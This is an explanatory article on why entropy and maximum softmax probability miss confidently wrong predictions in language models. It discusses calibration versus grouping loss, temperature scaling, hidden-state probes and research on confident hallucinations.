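# Why entropy and maximum softmax probability miss confidently wrong predictions

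## What do entropy and maximum softmax probability say about a prediction?

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers widely use these probabilities to detect likely errors, because the model produces them with every prediction. Two numbers usually summarize the distribution. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability of the most likely piece, and entropy measures how widely the probability is spread. Monitoring software flags a prediction as doubtful if the probability is spread over many pieces, and accepts it if nearly all the probability is on one. Both measures therefore miss the error when the model assigns almost all the probability to a wrong piece.

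### From text to an output distribution

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and it has a fixed vocabulary of them. It first replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as adding to the vector instead of overwriting it. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block then processes the result. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for a given token at a given layer is that token's hidden state. For example, Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model that Kazei (2026) examined closely in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, has 28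 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers.

After the last layer the model multiplies the final hidden state by one more table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, which has an entry for every token in the vocabulary. In Qwen3-1.7B that means about 152,000 tokens. Out comes one raw score per token, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. For token i with logit zᵢ,

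pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. The resulting list is the output distribution. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the whole last step as softmax(W·LN(h)), where h is the final hidden state, LN rescales it, and W is the unembedding matrix.

### One example, all the scores

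If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 4.585, 0 and 0, the exponentials of those logits are 98, 1 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

| Score | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | largest pᵢ | 0.98 |
| Margin | largest pᵢ minus second largest | 0.97 |
| Entropy | −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ | 0.112 nats |
| Answer log-probability, if the answer is just the top token | ln p(answer) | −0.020 |
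| Next-token loss, if the top token comes next | −ln p(actual next token) | 0.020 |
| Next-token loss, if either other token comes next | −ln p(actual next token) | 4.605 |

The entropy is 0.98 × 0.0202 + 2 × 0.01 × 4.605 = 0.112 nats, where a nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. More than four fifths of it comes from the two tokens with probability 0.01 each. Entropy over three tokens ranges from 0, when one token has all the probability, to ln 3 = 1.099, when all three are equally likely, so 0.112 counts as a confident prediction.

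Entropy is the average of the possible losses, each weighted by its probability, so it equals the expected loss if the model's probabilities are right. If they are calibrated, meaning that predictions made at 0.98 come true 98 times in 100, the average loss over many such positions will be about 0.112. But the loss at any single position will be either 0.020 or 4.605, which is 228 times as large.

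The first four values in the table are available as soon as the model has run, but the loss can't be computed until the next token is known. That token doesn't change the MSP, the margin, the entropy or any other score computed from those three probabilities alone.

MSP and entropy can rank predictions differently. Suppose one distribution has two tokens at 0.6 and 0.4, and another has one token at 0.6 and forty at 0.01. MSP is 0.6 for both, but entropy is 0.67 nats for the first and 2.15 for the second. The second is therefore much less certain by entropy, though it is more certain by the margin between the top two probabilities, which is 0.59 against 0.2. Which score is right depends on the task. The disagreement between MSP and entropy mostly disappears when MSP is near the top of its range. With an MSP of 0.98 and a vocabulary of 152,000, entropy must lie between 0.10 and 0.34 nats, on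 a scale that reaches 11.9, so switching from MSP to entropy can do very little to catch confident errors.

People often compute these scores on less than the full distribution. Many commercial interfaces return at most the top 20 token probabilities at each step, so Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, had to leave the remaining tokens out of the entropy sum. This made little difference when they checked it against the full vocabulary. For multiple-choice questions, *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) keeps only the probabilities of the letters A to E, rescales them to add up to 1, and divides their entropy by its maximum, ln 5.

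### From tokens to whole answers

Most answers run to several tokens, and then the scores need combining. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it, and the answer log-probability is the sum of their logarithms:

ln P(answer) = Σₜ ln p(tokenₜ | everything before it)

A product shrinks with length whatever the content. Ten tokens at 0.95 each give 0.60. So researchers often divide the sum by the number of tokens, which gives a mean log-probability; a mean of −0.05, as Kazei notes, corresponds to about 0.95 per token. Others average the entropy or the margin over positions, or, like *Functional Entropy* (2026) in its tests on computer code, also try the lowest token probability in the answer, on the idea that one shaky token may spoil the rest. (A warning about abbreviations: some papers write MSP for maximum *sequence*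 probability, the product above. Here it always means the probability of one token.)

Long answers pose a further difficulty. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva et al., 2024) notes that token probabilities mix several kinds of uncertainty. A model may split probability between "died in 1820" and "passed away in 1820", which lowers the probability of each even though the date is not in doubt. Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning, is one attempt to remove this uncertainty about wording. In the paper's benchmark, plain answer probability did well on outputs of one or two characters, scoring 0.71 on a scale where 0 is random rejection of answers and 1 is perfect rejection, but it scored only 0.26 on outputs of more than 210 characters.

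### Where the baseline came from

The usual measure of how well a warning score separates right from wrong predictions is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the score ranks a random wrong prediction as riskier than a random right one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. If a model makes three right predictions, with MSPs of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.80, and two wrong ones, with MSPs of 0.98 and 0.60, there are six pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. The error at 0.60 looks riskier than all three right predictions, but the error at 0.98 looks riskier than only one of them. Four of the six pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.67. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every MSP would leave it unchanged.

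Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, made MSP the reference point for detecting mistakes. They trained ordinary classifiers on images and text, ranked the test predictions by MSP, and measured how well the ranking separated mistakes from correct predictions. The AUROC was 0.97 for handwritten digits, 0.87 for photographs in a hundred categories and 0.82 for film reviews classified as positive or negative. For speech, they tested whether MSP could pick out recordings unlike the training data, because a transcription is seldom simply right or wrong. They also tried measuring how far the distribution lies from a uniform one, which is equivalent to ranking by entropy in reverse, and the results were very similar to those of MSP.

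In the same tables, the wrong predictions had a mean MSP of 86 percent on the digits, 74 percent on the film reviews and 66 percent on the photographs. Given random noise, the digit classifier assigned its predicted digit an average probability of 91 percent. The paper attributes these high probabilities to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities, and calls the predicted probability "a misleading confidence proxy when viewed in isolation". The digit classifier could still reach an AUROC of 0.97 with errors that averaged 86 percent, because AUROC depends only on whether right predictions score higher than wrong ones, and on the digits they mostly did.

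That work is ten years old and its networks were tiny by present standards, but the scores are still competitive. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods on models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The probability of the answer ranked second overall, behind two methods that compare several sampled answers, and first among those that need only one run of the model. But its AUROC on trivia questions ranged from 0.60 with Llama-3.2-3B to 0.85 with Qwen3-4B, and on school arithmetic with Qwen3-1.7B it was 0.47, no better than guessing. A single AUROC for "MSP" or "log-probability" therefore means little unless the model and task are also reported.

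Vashurin and colleagues complain that many studies leave out the plain answer probability and compare their methods with entropy scores that often do worse. A decent output score can be hard to beat. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a fitted entropy score predicted whether a model would be sensitive to shortcuts in each of 135 families of physics questions, with an AUROC of 0.727. A score from the model's hidden states was 0.033 higher, a difference well within the noise for such a small set.

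### Reading the hidden state

That competing score came from a probe. A linear probe multiplies each entry of a hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Researchers train the probe's weights on labelled examples and leave the model unchanged. A probe on a hidden state of 2,048 numbers has 2,049 values to learn, far fewer than the model has. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted a separate probe at each layer of image networks and suggested thinking of probes as thermometers placed at many points. The label can be anything. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier of this type that used layer 12 of Llama-3-8B to tell true statements from false ones with 94 percent accuracy, after some processing of the activations. Such a result shows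 that a weighted sum can pick up the information, but as Kazei says, it does not show whether the model uses it.

### Two meanings of "wrong"

A probe or an output score can predict error only as its labels define it, and the literature uses two definitions.

In the first sense, a prediction is wrong when the next-token loss is high. Researchers run the model along an existing text and compare each prediction with the token that actually follows. Where the distribution looked certain but the actual token had low probability, the position is a *confident high-loss token*. A high loss need not involve anything false. If a model gives 0.98 to "coffee" after "she poured herself a cup of" and the novelist wrote "gin", the loss is large even though nobody has made a mistake. Conversely, in a text that repeats a popular myth, the false word may have a low loss. Carmichael (2026) uses this sense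 of wrong in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, where probes learn to predict whether the loss at a position is higher than expected from the MSP and the size of the hidden state. Carmichael states that this target is no claim about "reasoning correctness or semantic truth".

In the second sense, the model answers a question and the answer is false. When it gives a false answer with high probability, or repeats the same one across samples, it has given a *confidently wrong answer*. The loss can't be used to label these answers as wrong. If the software always picks the most likely token, the loss on the model's own output is −ln MSP, which is low whenever the model is confident, whether or not the answer is true. The label has to come from a reference answer, a human, or a second model acting as grader.

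Given Kazei's question about who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, Qwen3-1.7B confidently named the wrong person. The winner was Rod Steiger. Across all 784 questions, the model's correct answers averaged about 0.90 probability per token and its other answers about 0.86, with heavy overlap between the two groups. The five most confident false answers were all at about 0.95, above the average for correct answers.

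## Why can a prediction look certain and still have a high loss?

Entropy equals the expected loss when the model's probabilities are right. When they are wrong, or right only on average over many contexts, the loss can be much higher than the entropy.

### What entropy leaves out

Call the output distribution p. Let q be the true next-token distribution, meaning how often each token would follow if the same context came up many times. Then

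expected loss = Σᵢ qᵢ (−ln pᵢ)

and subtracting the entropy, which weights the same losses by pᵢ instead of qᵢ, gives

expected loss − entropy = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ)(−ln pᵢ)

Each token's contribution to this gap is its true frequency minus its predicted probability, multiplied by the loss when it occurs. The earlier distribution, with one token at 0.98 and two at 0.01, has an entropy of 0.112 nats. If r is the true chance that the top token is wrong, the gap is (r − 0.02) × 4.585, which is zero when r is 2 percent. When r is 20 percent, the gap is 0.825 and the expected loss is 0.94, more than eight times the entropy. When r is zero, the gap is negative and the expected loss is only 0.020.

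The multiplier 4.585 is the difference between the top logit and the other two, so it grows with confidence. For two tokens at 0.6 and 0.4, it is only 0.405. One extra percentage point of risk therefore adds 0.046 nats to the expected loss in the confident case and 0.004 in the doubtful one. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) derives the same gap for predictions with two possible outcomes, and for a family of loss functions. The paper also points out that at a probability of exactly one half, the loss is ln 2 whichever outcome occurs, so entropy equals the loss exactly even if the true probability is far from one half.

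Suppose that two contexts produce the same p, but the risk is zero in one and 20 percent in the other. Entropy, MSP, the margin and every other function of p have the same value in both contexts, while the gap is −0.09 in the first and 0.83 in the second. With labelled data, one can measure the average gap over all contexts that share this p and correct for it, but one can't tell from p which of those contexts have the larger gap.

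### Where confident errors come from

A calibrated model must make some confident errors. Of 1,000 predictions made with 0.98 confidence, about 20 should be wrong, and if none were, the model would be underconfident. Each of the 20 has a loss of 4.605, so together they account for 82 percent of the total loss.

Miscalibration adds errors beyond that number. If 100 of the 1,000 are wrong, the mean loss rises to 0.479 while the entropy stays at 0.112. Such miscalibration is common in models after instruction tuning, and can be found by counting errors on labelled data.

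Unequal risk is harder to notice. Suppose 900 of the predictions have no risk of error and the other 100 each have a 20 percent risk. That again makes 20 errors in 1,000, so the model is calibrated and its mean loss equals its entropy, 0.112. But the mean loss is 0.94 on the 100 and 0.02 on the 900. A signal that picks out the 100 catches all 20 errors, with 80 false alarms, whereas a random 100 would catch 2. If all 1,000 predictions instead had a 2 percent risk, no signal could do better than random choice.

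Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, use a decomposition that separates these cases. *Calibration loss* is the cost of scores that differ from the observed frequencies. *Grouping loss* is the cost of giving one score to cases whose true probabilities differ. *Irreducible loss* would remain even if the model's output were q itself. Grouping and irreducible loss together make up the refinement loss, which is what perfect recalibration would leave behind. For the log loss, the first two are average Kullback–Leibler divergences, and the third is the average entropy of q. With the errors split evenly between the two unlikely tokens, the examples come out like this, in nats:

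| 1,000 predictions at 0.98 | Errors | Entropy | Mean loss | Calibration | Grouping | Irreducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every context at 2% risk | 20 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0 | 0 | 0.112 |
| 900 at no risk, 100 at 20% | 20 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.064 |
| Every context at 10% risk | 100 | 0.112 | 0.479 | 0.084 | 0 | 0.394 |

The two cases with 20 errors have the same scores, the same accuracy and the same mean loss. Both pass a calibration check, but a better monitor could improve error detection only in the case with grouping loss.

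Calibration also depends on which questions a user asks. For a user who works only with the 100 risky contexts, the model is right 80 percent of the time at a stated confidence of 98 percent. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that calibration is a property of a score and a set of questions together, so changing the questions can destroy it even if the model stays the same.

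### How unequal the risk is in real models

Grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody observes q. Perez-Lebel and colleagues could estimate only a lower bound. They took predictions with similar scores, divided them into regions using a decision tree on the activations of the network's next-to-last layer, and compared the fraction correct in each region. Across 15 image classifiers, they found little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs, but most of the networks had a substantial amount on paintings, tattoos and origami of the same objects. Similarly, in a language model they had trained to recognize five topics, they found no evidence of grouping loss on those topics but clear evidence on five new ones. These results suggest that grouping loss is mainly a problem with unfamiliar inputs.

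Later work finds the same problem more widely in larger language models. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, tested 12 base models (models before instruction tuning) on four benchmarks. They trained a representation of the inputs that places questions with similar calibration errors close together, then looked for regions of overconfidence and underconfidence. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, the worse region had a calibration error at least 0.06 above the overall figure. These regions held 41 percent of the test questions on average. Other combinations were overconfident by about the same amount everywhere, so a single correction would be enough for them. Averaging over neighbours in the raw hidden states, instead of in the trained representation, mostly recovered the general overconfidence without the separate regions.

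Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and scored confidence in each answer by its agreement with other sampled answers. The scores were close to calibrated overall and satisfactory for Americans and French people, but very poor for almost all the Indian and Chinese people in the set. This shows that a good overall figure can hide unequal risk. It does not show how large the effect is for entropy or MSP, because this confidence score comes from sampling and not from token probabilities.

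Gollakota and colleagues study when a *loss predictor*, a separate model trained to estimate the loss on each input, can improve on the base model's own entropy. They prove that any improvement is tied to a failure of multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated within a large family of groups and not only overall. If the loss predictor estimates the loss with a mean squared error α lower than entropy's, one can construct a test that reveals a multicalibration failure of at least α/2. Conversely, a suitable failure of size β yields a loss predictor that improves on entropy by at least β². When the loss predictor uses hidden states, the groups are those that can be computed from hidden states.

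If a probe predicts the loss better than entropy does, the model could have given better probabilities using what it had already computed. A probe could not beat entropy on a model without such failures. The theorem covers two-outcome predictions with bounded losses, and applying it to the log loss requires extra limits on extreme probabilities. The experiments used small classifiers on credit and bank-marketing data, where loss predictors helped most with the badly calibrated classifiers and hardly at all with the well-calibrated ones.

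### What temperature scaling can repair

The usual remedy for miscalibration is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for modern neural networks in 2017. It divides every logit by a single number T before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Developers choose the temperature T that minimizes the loss on labelled data. A value above 1 flattens the distribution. In the example with 100 errors, T = 1.59 lowers the top probability from 0.98 to 0.90 and the mean loss from 0.479 to 0.394, which removes all of the calibration loss. In the example of unequal risk, the best T is 1, so nothing changes. No other value would help find the errors either, because all 1,000 predictions have the same logits and so get the same probabilities at any T.

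Temperature scaling can change how predictions with different logits rank by confidence, but not by much. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give an example with three possible answers. One input has logits −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At T = 1 their top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512. At T = 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second input now ranks higher. Such swaps require a particular pattern among the lower logits and can't happen with only two possible answers. On photographs in a hundred categories, temperature scaling consistently improved the calibration of three networks but barely changed how well they could set aside their likely errors. Averaging five separately trained networks helped more with this because it changed the ranking.

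More flexible corrections of a single score have the same limit. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.9. Eighty percent of its answers are right, and the rest all confuse minutes with hours. Changing 0.9 to 0.8 makes the score perfectly calibrated and lowers the mean squared error from 0.17 to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 is entirely grouping loss. Anyone who knew which questions involved converting between minutes and hours could predict every error, but the corrected score is 0.8 for every answer.

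Recalibration can make grouping loss worse because it may merge scores that were separate. Chen and colleagues applied isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from score to accuracy, to LLaMA-7B's answers about who composed various songs. Calibration loss fell from 0.256 to 0.002, but estimated grouping loss rose from 0.047 to 0.088. Fitting a separate correction for each of several groups, identified from the model's top-layer activations, reduced grouping loss to 0.009. This method showed no advantage on open-ended questions.

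Fixed thresholds also carry a practical risk. In one test by Dey and colleagues, on mathematics problems, software accepted an answer without review if its score was at least 0.90. Recalibration lowered the highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the share of answers accepted fell from 73 percent to zero.

Calibration and ranking can therefore improve separately. If a score always equals the model's overall accuracy on a set of questions, it is perfectly calibrated on that set but can't help find errors, because every answer gets the same score. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 had a lower average calibration error than the 4-billion version (0.116 versus 0.163), but their average AUROCs were almost the same (0.810 and 0.806).

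### Entropy still carries some signal

Entropy still contains some information about error, although Gamal Eldin (2026) concludes otherwise in *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems*. The paper argues that entropy should give no indication of whether an answer is right, because it is completely determined by the model's weights, the sampling temperature and the context, and no measure of error enters the calculation.

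The weights and the context determine a prediction's entropy, but entropy can still be closely related to the risk of error, because that risk also depends on the context. Suppose a calibrated model gives its top token a probability of 0.98 in one context and 0.50 in another. The second prediction has higher entropy and is 25 times as likely to be wrong. If entropy were uninformative because the weights and the context determine it, every other internal signal would be uninformative too, since they also determine the hidden states.

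In Gamal Eldin's data, GPT-4o-mini attempted 1,000 problems at each of three levels of difficulty. Its accuracy fell from 95 to 82 to 62 percent, while its mean entropy stayed nearly flat at 0.172, 0.167 and 0.186 nats. Three Llama models gave similarly flat averages on physics problems, though with only six problems per category. The paper counted entropy as flat if the category averages differed by less than 0.10 nats. The largest Llama model's averages were all about 0.10 nats, so its entropy could have nearly doubled from one category to the next and still counted as flat.

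A more serious problem is that these figures are averages over whole categories. They don't compare the entropy of right and wrong answers within a category, which is the comparison a monitor relies on. Each figure also averages over every token of a worked solution, so a few uncertain steps among hundreds of routine words may barely change it. The results do suggest that mean entropy is a poor guide to which set of problems is harder.

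*Know When You're Wrong* tested how well a normalized confidence score separates right from wrong answers on GSM8K, the same school arithmetic collection that served as the easy level for GPT-4o-mini. The AUROC was 0.77 for the smaller Qwen3 model and 0.79 for the larger. Confidence also helped detect mistakes in older, simpler systems. When Hendrycks and Gimpel trained networks to label parts of speech, MSP detected mistakes with an AUROC of 0.96 on newspaper text and 0.89 on tweets. But Ou and colleagues got a near-random result on school arithmetic, so a general argument about entropy can't establish whether confidence will separate right from wrong answers in a given setting.

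### Randomness in the text and ignorance in the model

Researchers often divide uncertainty into two parts. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome being predicted, and *epistemic* uncertainty comes from the limits of the model or its training data. More training can reduce the epistemic part but not the aleatoric part.

A single output distribution doesn't show whether a model is uncertain because the outcome is random or because the model lacks knowledge. After "the coin came up", a good model gives about 0.5 each to "heads" and "tails". After "the village church was completed in", it might give 0.5 each to 1871 and 1872 because its training data didn't establish the year. The entropy is 0.69 nats in both cases. But the true distribution q is even for the coin, while for the church it puts all its probability on one year, so a local historian who knew the year would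 have a loss of zero.

The same ambiguity exists when the model is confident. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.98 to the usual ending of a stock phrase, and 2 percent of writers choose another word. Then p matches q, and no signal could improve the prediction. Suppose instead that it gives 0.98 to each of its answers to 1,000 factual questions, and 20 of them are false. Each answer is either true or false, so someone with the right knowledge could identify exactly those 20.

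What counts as irreducible therefore depends on the information available. A model's hidden states are computed from its weights and the input text, so they can't add information about the question beyond what the text contains. As Gollakota and colleagues explain, their advantage is computational, because the network has already computed features that a simple probe could not compute from the raw words. A second model or a human expert, by contrast, can add facts that the first model never had.

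A model can also concentrate its probability on a false answer. If it was trained on many repetitions of a false claim, it may give that claim a probability of 0.98, and its entropy will then be as low as for a well-established fact.

Conversely, a wide spread doesn't necessarily mean that any of the answers are wrong. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) illustrates this with a confidence score based on agreement among sampled answers. When the correct responses all named acetaminophen, the score was 0.9. On a question with several correct answers, the responses were just as accurate but named different ones, and the score fell to 0.3, as low as if the disagreement had come from errors.

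### What each output step discards

"The output" can mean anything from the full vector of logits to a single entropy value, and these contain very different amounts of information. For a model like Qwen3-1.7B, the steps are:

| Step | What it discards |
|---|---|
| Final hidden state to rescaled state | The overall length of the vector |
| Rescaled state to logits | Nothing, if the columns of the unembedding matrix are linearly independent |
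| Logits to probabilities | The common level of the logits: adding 10 to all of them changes no probability |
| Probabilities to a top-20 list | The probabilities of all the other tokens |
| Probabilities to MSP or entropy | Which tokens are likely, and everything about the shape except one number |

The step to logits turns 2,048 numbers into about 152,000, so there are far more equations than unknowns. Under the independence condition in the table, anyone with the unembedding matrix can solve for the rescaled hidden state, apart from rounding error. Any linear probe on that state then has an exact equivalent on the logits. Softmax removes only the logits' common level, which some error scores use. Nearly all the information loss happens when a monitor reduces the distribution to one number.

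This also limits what the identity for loss minus entropy can prove. Every function of p has the same value in two contexts with the same p, but two real contexts almost never produce exactly the same 152,000 probabilities. A classifier trained on the full vector could therefore learn which patterns go with unusual risk. Entropy and MSP can't identify these patterns, because very different distributions can have the same entropy or the same MSP. So if a probe on the final hidden state beats entropy, the extra information may well be in the full output too. This may not hold for a probe on an earlier layer, since the network may compute something there that no longer appears in its final state.

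Dey and colleagues came close to comparing these levels directly. They used four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, 3,270 yes-or-no questions and 1,172 multiple-choice science questions. Some of their predictors of correctness used only the probability of the chosen answer. Others used the probabilities of all the allowed answers and which answer the model chose, and those with the most inputs also used hidden states.

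Reducing the richest predictor to an increasing function of the single probability made it clearly worse in five of the eight combinations of model and test, raising its mean squared error by 0.010 to 0.017. It was less certain whether hidden states improved on the full set of answer probabilities. They lowered the error for two of the models on the yes-or-no questions, by 0.008 and 0.011, but the other six comparisons were inconclusive. The full set contained only a handful of answer probabilities, so a predictor trained on all the logits would have been a stricter comparison for the hidden states.

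## What kinds of confidently wrong prediction are there, and how common are they?

Confident errors have several causes, and the cause determines whether any signal could have predicted the error. When a model gets a single token wrong, the cause may be the text itself. A false answer may repeat a falsehood from the training data, or the model may answer one wording of a question correctly and another incorrectly. Further training can also raise the model's confidence without making it more accurate.

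### When the text is at fault

Some confident high-loss tokens aren't mistakes by the model. The writer may have chosen an unusual word or made a typing error. For example, a model might give 0.98 probability to "attached" after "Please find the invoice" when the writer typed "atached". The dataset may also pair a question with the wrong answer. You can't distinguish these cases from real errors by the loss alone.

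Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, looked at where such tokens occur in fine-tuning, when developers train an existing model further on a narrower set of texts, which often weakens its other abilities. For each token in an answer, they plotted the entropy of the model's prediction against the probability it gave that token. They compared answers from an outside source, such as people or a stronger model, with answers the model had generated itself. The outside answers contained a clear cluster of tokens that were low on both measures, called *confident conflicts* in the paper, but the model's own answers had no such cluster.

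Much of that contrast follows from how sampling works. When a model samples from its own distribution, the true frequencies q are the probabilities p. At a position with 0.98 on one token, some other token appears 2 percent of the time, and the expected loss equals the entropy. Text from elsewhere may not follow p. The missing cluster doesn't mean that the model writes fewer falsehoods than the outside source, because a false sentence that it writes confidently is also made of high-probability tokens.

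In Diao and colleagues' word clouds, the conflicts are mostly specific names and terms ("Jayden", "modpacks"), rare technical words and noise. For their main experiment, a much larger model wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and they kept only those with the right final answer, so plain mathematical mistakes in the text should be rare. But the word clouds don't show what share of the conflicts were errors by the model.

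### What confident conflicts do in training

Training raises the logit of the token that came next in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's probability. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and one of the unlikely tokens comes next, training pushes the top logit down with a strength of 0.98 and the actual token's logit up with 0.99. If the three tokens were equally likely, the strengths would be 0.33 and 0.67. Diao and colleagues suspected that the stronger corrections overwrite general abilities. Removing every token in the lowest 15 percent on both entropy and probability from the loss nearly eliminated the forgetting.

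Their detailed figures are for a softer method, which multiplies each token's loss by the entropy of the top 20 tokens divided by ln 20. An entropy of 0.112 nats gives a weight of only 0.04. Average benchmark scores, in percent, were:

| | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | Qwen3-4B, general | GLM4-9B, mathematics | GLM4-9B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 68.3 | 81.1 | 34.5 | 76.6 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 69.4 | 76.5 | 40.1 | 70.6 |
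| Entropy-weighted fine-tuning | 69.3 | 80.1 | 39.4 | 72.7 |

The weighting prevented most of the forgetting in Qwen3-4B but only about a third of it in GLM4-9B. Most of Qwen3-4B's drop under standard fine-tuning came from one test of Chinese pronoun resolution, where its score fell from 85.2 to 74.5.

In another variant, the authors masked the lowest 15 percent of tokens by entropy alone, and the mathematics average fell to 65.6, below its starting value. They conclude that confident conflicts contain something the model needs to learn. They may be right, but this mask also removes tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly, so the drop can't be attributed to the conflicts alone.

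Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, treat the same tokens in the opposite way. They sort the vocabulary by probability and compare R, the rank of the actual token, with the rank that the model's own distribution would lead one to expect, E[R] = Σᵢ i·pᵢ, where pᵢ is the i-th largest probability. Their indicator is

I = 2^(1/log₂(R + 1) − 1/log₂(E[R] + 1))

and each token's weight in training is 1/I. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 the expected rank is 1.03. If the third-ranked token comes next, I is 0.72 and the weight is 1.39. If a hundred tokens are equally likely and the one ranked 60th comes next, the weight is 1.005. A confident conflict therefore gets extra emphasis here, whereas Diao and colleagues almost ignore it.

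Yu and colleagues report better mathematics results than with weights based on probability or entropy alone, and Diao and colleagues report that their method mainly reduced forgetting. Whether a model should learn from a confident conflict depends on whether the text or the model is right, which can't be determined from the entropy or the token's probability. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is confidently wrong to begin with, their method protects the error.

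Yu and colleagues also inserted noise into training text and measured what share of it fell in the most heavily weighted tenth of tokens. The share was 55 percent when they weighted by entropy, 40 percent by probability and 26 percent by their indicator. A random tenth would contain about 10 percent of the noise, so even the best of these scores gives noise too much weight.

### Falsehoods that the model learned

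A model can also be confident in a falsehood because its training text repeats it. Suppose that 98 of every 100 passages about how much of the brain people use repeat the myth that they use only ten percent. A model that minimizes average loss gives the myth a probability of 0.98, so it is calibrated as a predictor of text but wrong about the brain. Only evidence from outside the training text can reveal the error, because the model's probabilities match that text.

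*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) classifies a model's false answers by whether the model has the correct knowledge and how certain it is of the false answer.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Has the correct knowledge | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Lacks the correct knowledge | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The "uninformed guess" category includes both learned falsehoods and plausible inventions that have no source. The two can look identical in the model's output, and telling them apart would require searching the training data.

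Each model's knowledge was judged from six answers to each question, one generated by taking the most likely token at every step and five by sampling. On the quiz questions of TriviaQA, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were right all six times on about 66 percent of questions and never right on about 30 percent. On Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, the figures were about 31 and 62 percent, so few questions in either dataset got a mix of right and wrong answers.

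### Known answers that come out wrong

The same group (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) had earlier studied "certainty misalignment" on its own in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They used the same two question sets with the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They wanted to rule out the obvious explanation for a confident error, that the model never learned the right answer, so they counted a model as knowing an answer only if all six of its attempts matched the answer key.

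They then asked the known questions again after one of two introductions. In the Child setting, the user is working on a big school project and asks for help with the tricky parts. In the Alice-Bob setting, two students face a hard test, Alice is the smarter one, they only need to pass, and Bob will answer. The Alice-Bob text also contains deliberate spelling mistakes. In both settings, the prompt included one correctly answered example. An answer that no longer contained the right one counted as a hallucination, unless it was a synonym or near match. On TriviaQA, the base Mistral model in the Child setting gave 691 hallucinations and 18,916 correct answers.

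They measured certainty in three ways:

- the probability of the first token of the answer, after skipping filler such as "The answer is";
- the difference between the two highest probabilities at that position;
- semantic entropy, calculated from ten answers sampled at a temperature of 1 and grouped by meaning.

Each measure needs a threshold above which an answer counts as certain. The paper uses the value T* that minimizes the number of hallucinations above it plus the number of correct answers below it, calculated on equal numbers of hallucinations and correct answers. In the natural mixture, where correct answers far outnumber hallucinations, the best threshold would be lower, and more hallucinations would count as certain. Using a balanced sample therefore works against the paper's hypothesis.

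Even so, between 10 and 40 percent of the hallucinations were above the threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. Certainty in hallucinations was about the same for Gemma-2-27B as for the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly higher.

Predictions here often count as "certain" at probabilities well below 0.98. For base Mistral in the Child setting, the threshold on the first token's probability was 0.5. The paper gives one example for each of the six models. The base models' wrong answers had probabilities of 0.31, 0.42 and 0.49, and qualified as highly certain mainly because their semantic entropy was close to zero. Only the instruction-tuned models' examples, at 0.89, 0.98 and 0.99, look like cases in which MSP fails completely.

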